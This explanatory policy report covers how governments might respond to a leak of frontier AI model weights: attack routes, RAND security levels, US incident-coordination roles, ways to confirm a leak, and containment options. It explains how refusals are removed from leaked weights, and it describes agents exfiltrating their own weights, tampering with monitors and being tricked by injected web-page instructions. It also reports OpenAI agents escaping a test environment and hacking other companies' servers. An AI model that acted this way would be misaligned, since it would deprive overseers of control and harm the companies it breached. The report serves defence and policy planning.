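# Government emergency response to a confirmed leak of frontier AI model weights

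## What a weight leak is and what is known to have leaked

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model writes, codes or reasons well. The weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their frontier models closed, so customers can send requests over the internet and get answers, but they never get the weights. A weight leak happens when a copy of closed weights ends up outside the developer's control, by whatever route.

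Once a government has enough evidence of a leak to act on, its emergency response consists of whom it puts in charge, what it tries to stop and whom it tells. The leak concerns governments as well as the company that lost the file, because the developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it but can't monitor a leaked copy. Anthropic, for example, found people using its Claude models in ways that could support work on biological weapons. The company banned the accounts, reported them and strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could not have done any of this for a copy running on someone else's machines.

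### Why the file is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why the weights are worth more to a thief than anything else a developer owns. They are the product of data, algorithms and enormous computing power. The report cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the model, whoever holds the weights needs only computing power for inference (producing answers) and the architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together). RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Many employees know the architecture, which is small enough to memorise, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves.

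At RAND's per-token price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Prices and models have changed since 2024, but running a model still costs far less than making one, which is why the weights are worth stealing.

A leaked copy lacks some of the developer's safeguards from the start, and whoever has the file can soon remove the others. Filters on requests and answers, logs, and staff who look for abuse and close accounts all depend on the developer's own systems, so they don't cover a leaked copy. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, and this training is stored in the weights. The holder can reverse it by training the model further on examples in which a model answers dangerous requests, until the refusals fade. The holder can also use a related technique, "abliteration", which involves locating the internal activity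 that goes with refusing and editing the weights to suppress it.

Both methods are familiar from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". The same applies to a leaked closed model, which can be more dangerous because a developer who expects to keep the weights closed may leave dangerous abilities in the model and rely on filters and monitoring to control them. Developers who plan to publish the weights can first test the model as strangers will use it, and withhold it if the results are bad.

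How fast a copy can leave depends on simple arithmetic. If a model has *N* parameters (the individual weights), each stored in *b* bytes, and the link out of the building carries *r* bits per second, the copying time in seconds is

*t* = 8 × *N* × *b* / *r*

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in about 13 minutes, or roughly 14 with ordinary network overhead. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes a little over two hours. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles these times.

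RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since a terabyte leaving a network is easier to notice than a stolen password. This advantage applies only when the intruder sends the file quickly. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes about 93 days to send, and each day's traffic looks unremarkable. A government will almost never learn of a fast theft in time to interrupt it, but a slow one might be caught before the copy is complete if someone is measuring what leaves the network.

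Copying the model costs almost nothing, but running it is harder. The weights have to sit in the memory of specialised chips while the model runs, so a terabyte-sized model needs at least one large server. Serving thousands of users takes many servers and costs a good deal. Some proposed responses therefore target the chips rather than the file.

### Four events, and one that resembles them

*Outside theft* is theft by someone with no right of access to the weights. RAND catalogued 38 ways of reaching a developer's weights, including unpatched software, stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-in, and found evidence that attackers had already used the great majority of them in real attacks. SecurityWeek's coverage of RAND's framework noted that a capable intruder can copy the weights without altering the original, so the owner may never know. A foreign intelligence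 service would also have good reason to keep its copy secret, to protect its methods and to deny rivals the model.

*Insider release* starts with someone the developer trusted, whether an employee, a contractor, or an outside researcher or customer who received the file legitimately. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An insider may sell the weights to a single buyer or post them publicly. That choice matters more to the response than the insider's job, because a buyer who keeps the file private leaves the government one holder to pursue, while a public posting may produce thousands within a day.

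*Self-exfiltration* means that an AI system copies its own weights out of the developer's control without being told to. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents broke out of a secure testing environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also reportedly breached a second company, Modal Labs, through a security gap in code that one of its customers was running there. Escaping a test and breaking into other companies' systems is different from copying out a model's weights, but the incident weakens the assumption that every leak must have a human thief. If a model did copy itself out, investigators might find nobody to arrest or bargain with, and the developer would have to ask whether it could trust other instances of the same model, still working inside the company, to help.

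*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another so that it takes on some of the other's abilities. According to Just Security, people allegedly linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek did this with data drawn through OpenAI's public interface. No weights leave the developer, but RAND lists distillation among its attack vectors because its study covers "mimicry" of weights as well as theft. The distinction matters for an emergency plan because a distilled model is a new set of numbers, so there is no stolen file to identify or recover.

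People easily mistake unauthorised use of a closed model for a leak. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter essay, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. This let them use the model but did not give them its weights. Criminals also hijack companies' accounts with AI providers and resell the access. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites Google's investigators on cases where the fraudulent charges reached $1 million before the victims cut the intruders off. Cutting off access ended the misuse in those cases, but it would not stop someone who had a copy of the weights.

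### How well developers guard their weights

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to give companies and officials a common vocabulary. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system can probably withstand, and includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Operations it should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
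| SL2 | Most professional, opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups making a low-priority attempt |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, when they want one target badly |

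At SL2, a developer keeps weights on servers and off laptops, and tracks the copies on its network. SL3 adds protection against the developer's own staff. Few people may access the weights, they work through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. At SL4, the developer isolates the storage and installs hardware that limits how fast data can leave, so that copying the weights would take months or years instead of minutes. SL5 has to withstand attackers whose expertise the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes as "years ahead of the public state of the art".

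RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts, who rated how feasible each form of attack was for each class of attacker. The experts agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states, so the upper levels are less well supported than the lower ones. RAND presents the levels as guidance, not as a compliance standard. Rating a company "at SL3" is therefore an assessor's judgement, and another competent assessor might rate the company half a level higher or lower.

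On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. On its own, this report would be thin evidence. According to Daily Sabah's account of the story, the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

Some other evidence supports it. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, as saying on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". The article also reports that Anthropic, in an August 2026 risk report, acknowledged that its protections would not be enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said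 it believed no leading developer had yet reached the necessary level. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, and the admission about insiders fits Rosen's assessment, since a company at SL3 should be able to stop insiders. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments.

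It makes little difference to a government's plan whether the two companies are at SL3 or slightly below it. Either way, they are exposed to the ordinary operations of a capable state, which protection below SL4 is not meant to stop. The companies are unlikely to close this gap quickly. Rosen told the newspaper that stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow the development of new models.

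### The public record

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) stated that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This appears to conflict with RAND, which in 2024 counted at least one leading model, and arguably a second, as "irreversibly leaked".

Both statements can be true because they count different events. The *International AI Safety Report* refers to theft. RAND's footnote cites Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had shared it with researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. In each case the copy came from someone who had received the weights with the developer's permission. Both are therefore insider releases in the broad sense, and neither required breaking into a developer's systems. RAND's word "irreversibly" reflects the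 fact that the files circulated in public, which is also why these leaks are publicly known.

A secret theft would leave no such trace. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Suppose, for illustration, that one successful state theft in ten comes to light. A single theft would then have a nine in ten chance of staying out of the public record, so the lack of a confirmed case would be only weak evidence that no theft had happened.

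In autumn 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to five AI developers about the matter. A single member of Congress cannot compel an answer, which requires a committee subpoena. Even a candid reply could cover only what the company had detected.

Of the breaches reported since, the closest to a weight leak was at Fireworks AI, which runs and customises models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts in early October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's finding that this breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese site DoNews, describes the incomplete models more precisely as unfinished model weights belonging to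 a few customers. Later that month, as Greig reports, attackers compromised an outside cloud provider and from there reached Fireworks' development machines.

Weights probably did reach criminals in October 2026, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they belonged to a frontier developer. The reports do not identify whose models the intruders reached, and at least one large customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which anyone could have downloaded. Fireworks attributes the first breach to a criminal group seeking money, and such attacks generally aim to steal and resell access. The case still matters to governments because protection at the developer's headquarters would not have helped: the weights sat with a service provider, and part of the damage came through that provider's own supplier. The cases on record are public releases of once-leading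 models by people who held them legitimately and a criminal breach involving unfinished models. No theft of a closed frontier model from its developer has been publicly confirmed.

### Three views of the response

With no such theft to learn from, proposals for a response start from different ideas of what a leak is. On the cyber-incident view, it is a major breach of a company, and the government should handle it with the agencies, reporting channels and procedures it already uses for such breaches. Supporters of the containment view think the danger lies in the copy itself, and they want the government to stop the weights from spreading or being run, or to stop the thief, while that is still possible. Supporters of the adaptation view think that a copy, once made, is permanent, and that effort spent chasing it would do more good if spent speeding up defences. They regard a leak as shortening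 the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether anyone can recover a copy or keep it from running, and whether that depends on if one foreign intelligence service holds the file in secret or thousands of people have downloaded it. Another is how much the leaked model adds to what is already public. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, told CBS News that K3 trails the best closed models but beats some of them at particular tasks. If open models are only months behind, even successful containment would delay access to similar capabilities by only months.

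Existing agencies may not have the legal power to direct a developer, cloud company or chip supplier in the first hours after a leak is confirmed. Someone also has to decide what to do when one agency wants to monitor the thief secretly and another wants to warn the public. Software makers can fix the flaws that a leaked model would help attackers find, but only if someone tells them about the leak, and each additional person who knows makes the thief more likely to learn that the theft has been discovered.

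## The view that it is a major cyber incident

Investigators need to reach a developer's servers within hours of a leak, and no government can build a new organisation in that time. Supporters of the cyber-incident view would therefore use the organisations that already handle large hacks. The United States has lead agencies with assigned roles, trained staff, and channels to technology companies that officials have practised using. Most weight leaks would also start in ways that staff at these agencies know well from other hacks. An FBI agent who has traced stolen files through rented servers abroad can trace a file of weights the same way, without knowing how a language model works.

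Using the ordinary cyber plan also avoids a delay at the start, because that plan begins with the intrusion. When a developer first notices an intruder, it may not know whether the intruder took weights, customer records or nothing. A plan written only for weights would not begin until someone had found out.

### Roles under PPD-41

In July 2016, President Barack Obama created the American arrangement for coordinating responses to cyber incidents by issuing *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41). The directive defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. Unauthorised copying of closed weights is a cyber incident because it breaches their confidentiality. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to do demonstrable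 harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The theft of a frontier model by a foreign state would almost certainly meet that test.

Federal agencies then do three jobs at the same time. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads *threat response*, which means pursuing the attacker. FBI agents collect evidence at the victim's site, work out who was responsible and look for chances to disrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), leads *asset response*, which means helping the victim fix the vulnerability and checking whether others have the same one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads *intelligence support*, which means learning what the adversary is doing and finding ways to weaken it. A hacked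 private company deals with its own customers, lawyers and press, and the government is normally not involved in that work.

If a model were stolen, the FBI would copy the servers' disks and trace where the file went. CISA would warn other AI developers that used the same vulnerable software, and intelligence analysts would look for signs of who was running the copy.

For a significant incident, the lead agencies work together in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG), a temporary team that can also include other agencies, foreign partners and companies. Senior committees of the National Security Council can order one, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing committee of senior officials from the main departments. Any two agencies that regularly sit on the Cyber Response Group can also have one formed by requesting it. A UCG forms automatically only when an incident affects infrastructure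 that the Secretary of Homeland Security has listed as infrastructure whose loss could be catastrophic. A leak from an AI developer would therefore trigger one automatically only if the developer were on that list.

The *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) required each participating agency to have a trained senior executive ready for UCG duty, to keep a cadre of qualified staff and to hold regular exercises. After a UCG dissolves, the chair of the Cyber Response Group must order a review and deliver a report within 30 days. The requirement doesn't prove that the staff are in place ten years later, but CISA has kept up the exercises. Its *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) covers a national exercise about attacks on cloud systems, with food and agriculture as the main sector affected. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands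 hiring* reported in late November 2026 that CISA had also added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected over 400 more.

The annex assigns each of 16 infrastructure sectors to a department that knows it, and that department joins the UCG when its sector is affected. This part of the arrangement fits AI companies less well, because AI developers have no sector of their own. The nearest is information technology, which is assigned to Homeland Security. The Commerce Department's standards institute employs the government's civilian specialists in testing AI models. Commerce sits on the Cyber Response Group but would join a UCG only if the other members brought it in.

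Officials also rate an incident's severity on a six-level scale, which Matthews described for Newsweek in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The right-hand column below illustrates where weight leaks might fall on the scale, and is not official guidance.

| Level | Meaning | A weight leak that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | An unexplained transfer from a server that holds weights |
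| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | Theft of an old model weaker than free ones |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider consequences | Theft of part of a frontier model |
| 3, orange | Measurable impact expected on national security, safety or the economy | A complete frontier model in the hands of one foreign intelligence service |
| 4, red | Severe, with significant consequences expected | A model with strong hacking abilities, posted for anyone to download |
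| 5, black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives | Attackers using the leaked model against power or water systems |

Officials can see the damage from a power cut or a hospital shutdown, but to rate a weight leak they would have to forecast what the holder will do. Two competent officials could therefore easily give ratings two levels apart on the same facts.

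Both documents behind this arrangement are under revision. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cited four people familiar with White House plans to re-examine the main policies on cyber operations and major attacks. PYMNTS's summary of that report listed PPD-41 among those policies. There is no public sign of a replacement, so the directive appears to remain in force. According to EdexLive, the White House said in November 2026 that it would move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council but gave no completion date. Because a White House official chairs the Cyber Response Group, the move could change who settles disputes during a response.

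The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which turns the directive into working procedures, also dates from 2016. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and closed public comment on 14 February 2025. In August 2025 the agency's web page, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*, still offered only a draft, and Matthews describes the 2016 plan as the existing framework. The draft, *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (CISA, 2024), describes response as containing an incident, removing the intruder and recovering, together with police and intelligence work to hold someone accountable. CISA also promised further planning documents for problems too specific for the general plan, and a supplement on model weights could be one of them. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency had given its staff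 guidance on major risks and its own ability to respond.

### SolarWinds

The best-known use of a UCG followed the SolarWinds hack of 2020. Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network-management program, and about 18,000 customers installed the updates. The security firm FireEye found the code while investigating a break-in on its own network, and made it public on 13 December. The same day, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products. By 16 December the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had announced a UCG. In early January its members said the operation was probably Russian and that they had so far identified fewer than ten federal agencies where the intruders had done more than plant the code. In April 2021 the government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service,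 imposed sanctions and stood down the UCG.

A joint team was working three days after disclosure, which is a good argument for the cyber-incident view. But the intruders had been inside some networks for months before anyone noticed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that agencies had shared information slowly and that uneven record-keeping had limited the evidence. Poor logs at an AI developer would limit the evidence in the same way.

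SolarWinds was also an espionage case, like the theft of a model by a foreign state, and the response removed the spies from the networks but did not recover what they had taken. Much of that was email, which loses value as it ages. The spies had also stolen the tools that FireEye used to test its clients' defences, which would keep working for as long as their targets stayed vulnerable. FireEye couldn't get the tools back, so on 8 December, before the UCG existed, it published more than 300 countermeasures to help others detect or block them. It could do so because it knew exactly how each tool behaved. Stolen weights are more like those tools than like emails, but nobody can write a similar list for a general-purpose model, because it can produce new attack code on request.

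### Sharing information about attacks on AI

CISA extended its channels to AI in January 2025 with the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. According to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*, contributors included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, working through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's group for cooperation with companies. The playbook has one checklist for reporting an attack in progress and another for reporting a newly found vulnerability. It also has other directions, including for reporting suspicious behaviour and passing on public information about a new attacker.

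A developer could use the attack checklist to report stolen weights. To judge the danger, officials would also need to know which model was stolen, whether the copy is complete and what the model can do without its safeguards. Only the developer can answer those questions quickly, but the playbook doesn't require it to, because participation is voluntary.

The playbook's definition of an incident covers theft. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quoted the definition as any occurrence that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of information stored on them. The slides listed model theft as an example.

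CISA had used a narrower definition when it began preparing the playbook. On 13 June 2024 it held a tabletop exercise, a talk-through of a simulated emergency, at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) described a four-hour session with more than 50 experts from government and industry. The definition used that day, as quoted by SecurityWeek, counted only incidents serious enough to disrupt the AI system's behaviour and require intervention. It would exclude a quiet theft of weights, because such a theft leaves the original untouched.

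That autumn Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, hosted another exercise in San Francisco, built around an attack on the financial sector. Participants tested a draft of the playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. They also examined their own response procedures and looked for information that companies and governments could share. Both sessions probably made later cooperation easier. As CISA described them, though, they centred on organisations whose AI systems had come under attack. A developer whose weights have leaked faces a different problem, because its model still works but someone else now has a copy.

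The channels depend heavily on personal trust. Officials and executives told Axios that the playbook followed three and a half years of work to make companies comfortable sharing confidential information. Jen Easterly, who directed CISA, and other senior officials left within days of the playbook's publication, while some Republican senators wanted to abolish the agency. The hiring in 2026 suggests that CISA's position has improved since, but new staff will have to earn the companies' trust again.

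### Two kinds of incident for one lost file

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published more specific advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, on 16 October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, which are systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term that federal documents have used since that autumn for AI systems of any capability.

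The first two practices concern preparation. Developers should give agents no more access than a task requires, restrict their network connections, and build ways to stop the agents quickly. They should focus particularly on any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. They should also train staff, rehearse incidents, and agree on how to score their severity.

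Practices 3 and 4 cover detection. In the National Law Review's summary, developers should monitor the model, the software around it, the machines and the network, and keep agents from tampering with the monitors. Practices 5 and 6 cover the response. Staff should preserve weights, logs and records of actions that controls blocked, while shutting down the agents involved and pausing similar ones. They should also have people verify the key facts, and cross-check with AI models from a different family than the suspect model. Under practice 7, nobody restarts the agents until tests show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident. Practices 8 to 10 cover reports to affected parties, the government and the public.

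The agencies wrote this advice mainly for what they call an SI control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's controls. They distinguish this from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, because the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident.

An agent that copied out its own weights unprompted would fit the definition of a control incident, while a thief who broke in and took the same file would cause an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A harder case is a thief who hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads, to trick it into sending the weights out. The agencies count an action as instructed if an adversary directed it, so they would not treat this as primarily a control incident, even though the developer's logs might show its own agent copying the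 file.

Whether a leak is labelled a cyber incident affects who hears about it. Developers must report cybersecurity incidents to CISA and law enforcement where the law requires it. The agencies then invite them to send AI-specific details voluntarily to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. A developer that thinks its agent malfunctioned might call the specialists first and lose a day before calling the FBI, while one that suspects theft might call the FBI and never tell the specialists.

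A wrong guess about the cause would also misdirect the technical work. A team that blames the agent may shut it down and study its reasoning while a human intruder keeps a working password. If the team blames an intruder instead, it may leave other instances of the same model running, or even use them to search the logs. Until the cause is clear, it is safer to do both sets of tasks, which cost little compared with a frontier model. The two kinds of incident can also overlap, as the agencies acknowledge. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. PPD-41 has an advantage here because its definition depends on what happened to the information, not on who or what moved it, so a UCG could handle either case.

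### Confirming a leak

An unconfirmed incident stays at level zero on the severity scale, so how quickly the emergency response starts depends on how quickly someone can show that the weights have leaked. Each kind of evidence for a leak can produce its own false alarms.

A developer can check its logs to see which accounts opened the weight files and how much data left its network. A terabyte sent to an unknown address soon after an unusual login is strong evidence of theft. But developers constantly move weights between data centres, backups and cloud providers, and a badly documented backup can look like theft. Logs can also miss a real theft if the intruder deletes entries or sends the file slowly. The Key Practices therefore call for logs that are hard to alter and for "canaries", decoys that no legitimate process should touch, though a careless employee or an automatic scan can still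 trip one.

If someone posts part of a file online or offers it for sale, the developer can compute the sample's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the data changes, and compare it with the hash of its own copy. A match shows that the seller has at least that piece. A mismatch doesn't rule out a leak, because converting the weights to a more compact format changes the hash but leaves essentially the same model. Investigators then have to compare the weights directly, and account for the fact that a thief can rearrange parts of a network without affecting its answers. Many offers will be frauds, such as an open-weight model under a new name. Even a genuine fragment doesn't prove that the seller has the rest, and it may come from an older version.

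**Fingerprinting.** Sometimes investigators can only send prompts to a suspicious service. They can choose prompts that bring out a model's peculiarities and compare the answers with the original's, or use secret phrases that the developer has trained the model to answer in a distinctive way. A match doesn't prove that the weights leaked, because a model distilled from the original may share some of its peculiarities, and a service reselling access to the real model through a hijacked account will match perfectly. Investigators can test for resale by sending the service a random string and searching the developer's request logs for it. If the string appears there, the developer's servers handled the request. If it doesn't, a copy may be running elsewhere, though a cloud partner with permission to host the model could also explain the result.

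A spy agency may overhear foreign officials discussing a stolen model, and this could be the only evidence of a careful state theft. But officials boast, hostile services plant false stories, and a source may confuse stolen weights with a stolen password. The agency may also be unable to tell the developer how it knows, so the developer can't check the claim against its own records.

A single alarm is weak evidence even from a good detector, because genuine thefts are rare. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 large transfers a day, its monitor wrongly flags one harmless transfer in 1,000, and a real theft happens once in three years. The monitor will produce about 1,095 false alarms for each real one. Suppose a second test never misses a theft and also errs once in 1,000 harmless cases. If an alarm passes this test too, the chance that it is real rises to about

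1,000 / (1,000 + 1,095) ≈ 48%

A third test of the same quality would raise the chance to about 99.9%. These figures are invented and assume that the tests' errors are independent. Two tests that rely on the same faulty log would raise the chance much less than two independent tests would.

Officials need more proof for some steps than for others. Saving logs, changing passwords and quietly alerting the FBI cause little disruption, so a developer should do them on the first serious suspicion. Publicly accusing a foreign government, or shutting down a service with millions of users, should wait until independent sources agree.

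### Where the view falls short

Specialists inside and outside government doubt that existing procedures are enough. In their May 2026 slides, Raunak and Cihon asked whether current guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from others, and announced work to update NIST's procedures for attacks on AI. In the abstract for a talk at the same workshop (NIST, 2026), Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that the standard phases of incident response all need rethinking when the target is a model. He also called the standard lifecycle proven, so he is arguing for adapting it rather than replacing it.

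*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda published in July 2026, also supports this view. It drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who ranked possible improvements to AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first for importance, and better sharing of incident information second. Playbooks for responding to AI incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness. So eighteen months after CISA published its own playbook, these experts still saw a need for better response plans. The ranking records their opinion and doesn't test how existing plans would perform. Some authors disclosed that they work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check the work.

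Under PPD-41, a UCG coordinates its member agencies but can't command them, and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment, which would matter as soon as agencies disagreed. Federal responders also generally leave it to the victim to notify other companies and the public. This is reasonable in an ordinary hack, where the victim bears much of the harm. After a weight leak, much of the danger falls on outsiders, such as a hospital that an attacker breaks into with the model's help, while the developer has commercial reasons to keep quiet. PPD-41 lets the government make a public statement when it has a significant interest in doing so, but it tells responders to coordinate with the victim as far as possible.

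The most serious objection is that helping the victim recover does not undo a leak. PPD-41 directs agencies to help the victim get back to normal, and after a ransomware attack, returning to normal removes much of the harm. A developer whose weights have leaked may never have stopped working normally, and the thief will still have the model after the developer rebuilds its servers and changes its passwords.

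Supporters of the cyber-incident view can find a partial answer in the directive's text. Threat response includes disrupting the attacker, and intelligence support includes weakening an adversary's capabilities. A UCG could therefore pursue the copy or help others prepare for its use under existing arrangements. But the directive and its annex give no guidance on which of these to attempt when the stolen model remains usable, or on when to stop. A UCG must dissolve once the agencies no longer need special coordination or one agency can manage what remains. Under that rule, officials might close the case within months, when the forensic work is done and the servers are clean, although the thief could use the model for years. A supplement on model weights would need another test for closing the case, such as whether freely available models have caught up with the stolen one.

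## The view that copies must be contained or the thief stopped

Under the ordinary cyber plan, officials could close the case once the developer's servers are clean. Supporters of containment would keep it open as long as an outsider can run the model. They would judge the response by how many people hold a working copy and how much computing power those people have, and they want the government to limit both while it still can.

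### Why a few copies are less dangerous than many

Every additional holder is another chance that someone will use the model to do serious harm. Suppose each of *n* holders has the same small chance *p* of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, a hundred holders create a risk of about 10%, a thousand create a risk of 63%, and ten thousand make serious harm almost certain. The figures are invented, but they show why supporters of containment care so much about the first hours. Stopping the spread at a hundred holders would keep the risk at about 10%, while cutting ten thousand holders to five thousand would leave it above 99%.

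A rival state that steals the weights is only one new holder, but it can do far more with the model than a criminal can. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen models to its own ends. *After Mythos*, a policy memo by Rosen and Covino, argues that a thief could copy American capabilities, shorten its own research and exploit weaknesses in systems already in use. The last is possible because anyone with the weights can search privately for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, then try them on the developer's public service.

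The further behind a state is, the more time a stolen model would save it. Rosen and Covino put China seven to eight months behind the American frontier and estimate that model performance doubles every four months. On those figures, stealing the best American model would give China nearly two doublings at once. A state with no advanced developers of its own, such as North Korea, would gain years. China's gain would shrink as its own developers caught up, so keeping a stolen model out of Chinese use would matter most in the first months and perhaps little after a year.

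### Three kinds of holder

A lone criminal or insider is the easiest holder to deal with. Police may be able to identify the person, who probably wants money and may not yet have passed the file on. In that case, the government has to reach the holder before they sell the file or post it publicly.

A foreign intelligence service has its own reasons to keep the file secret, so the number of copies may stay small without outside pressure. But police can't arrest the service, and it has computers that no American company controls.

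Once the weights have been posted publicly, there are too many holders to identify, and most of them have done nothing worse than download a file. The situation can also change after a private theft, because a buyer may post the file or a second thief may steal it from the first.

The table compares the main levers. The speeds are rough estimates for a government that has already confirmed the leak.

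| Lever | Speed | Criminal or insider | Foreign intelligence service | Public download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown notices and hash matching | Hours to days per site | Useful only if the holder posts the file | No effect | Removes the easiest copies to find |
| Checks by cloud providers | Minutes, once a provider knows which account | Useful if the holder rents computers | Little effect | Stops some large users |
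| Denial of chips | Months | Little effect | Limits the scale of use | Little effect |
| Seizure and arrest | Days at home; years or never abroad | The strongest lever | No effect on the copy | Punishes the source |
| Sanctions | Weeks to months | Little effect | Raises the cost of theft | Deters companies from using the model |
| Demand for deletion | A day to send | May work on someone facing prison | Unlikely to work | Works on people who obey the law |

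### Takedown notices and two public leaks

In a takedown notice, a copyright owner asks a website to remove a file. Sites have a strong reason to comply, because American law protects them from liability for what their users upload if they remove it promptly. With hash matching, a site automatically computes the hash of each upload, compares it with those of banned files and blocks any match within seconds. Both methods work only if the site hosting the file cooperates.

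Meta had to try to contain leaked weights in 2023. It announced its LLaMA models on 24 February and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop found the model easily available through several torrents. People who download a file by torrent also send pieces of it to others, so no central server holds the only copy. Also on 3 March, a user asked Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's official documentation.

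Meta sent its first takedown requests on 6 March. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Hugging Face complied and that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cautioned users against uploading the weights. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site for sharing software, to remove a program that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. GitHub took down the program and everything users had derived from it, a total of 403 collections of files. It acted within about a day, but the torrent had already been circulating for more than two weeks, and takedown notices could not remove copies on people's own drives.

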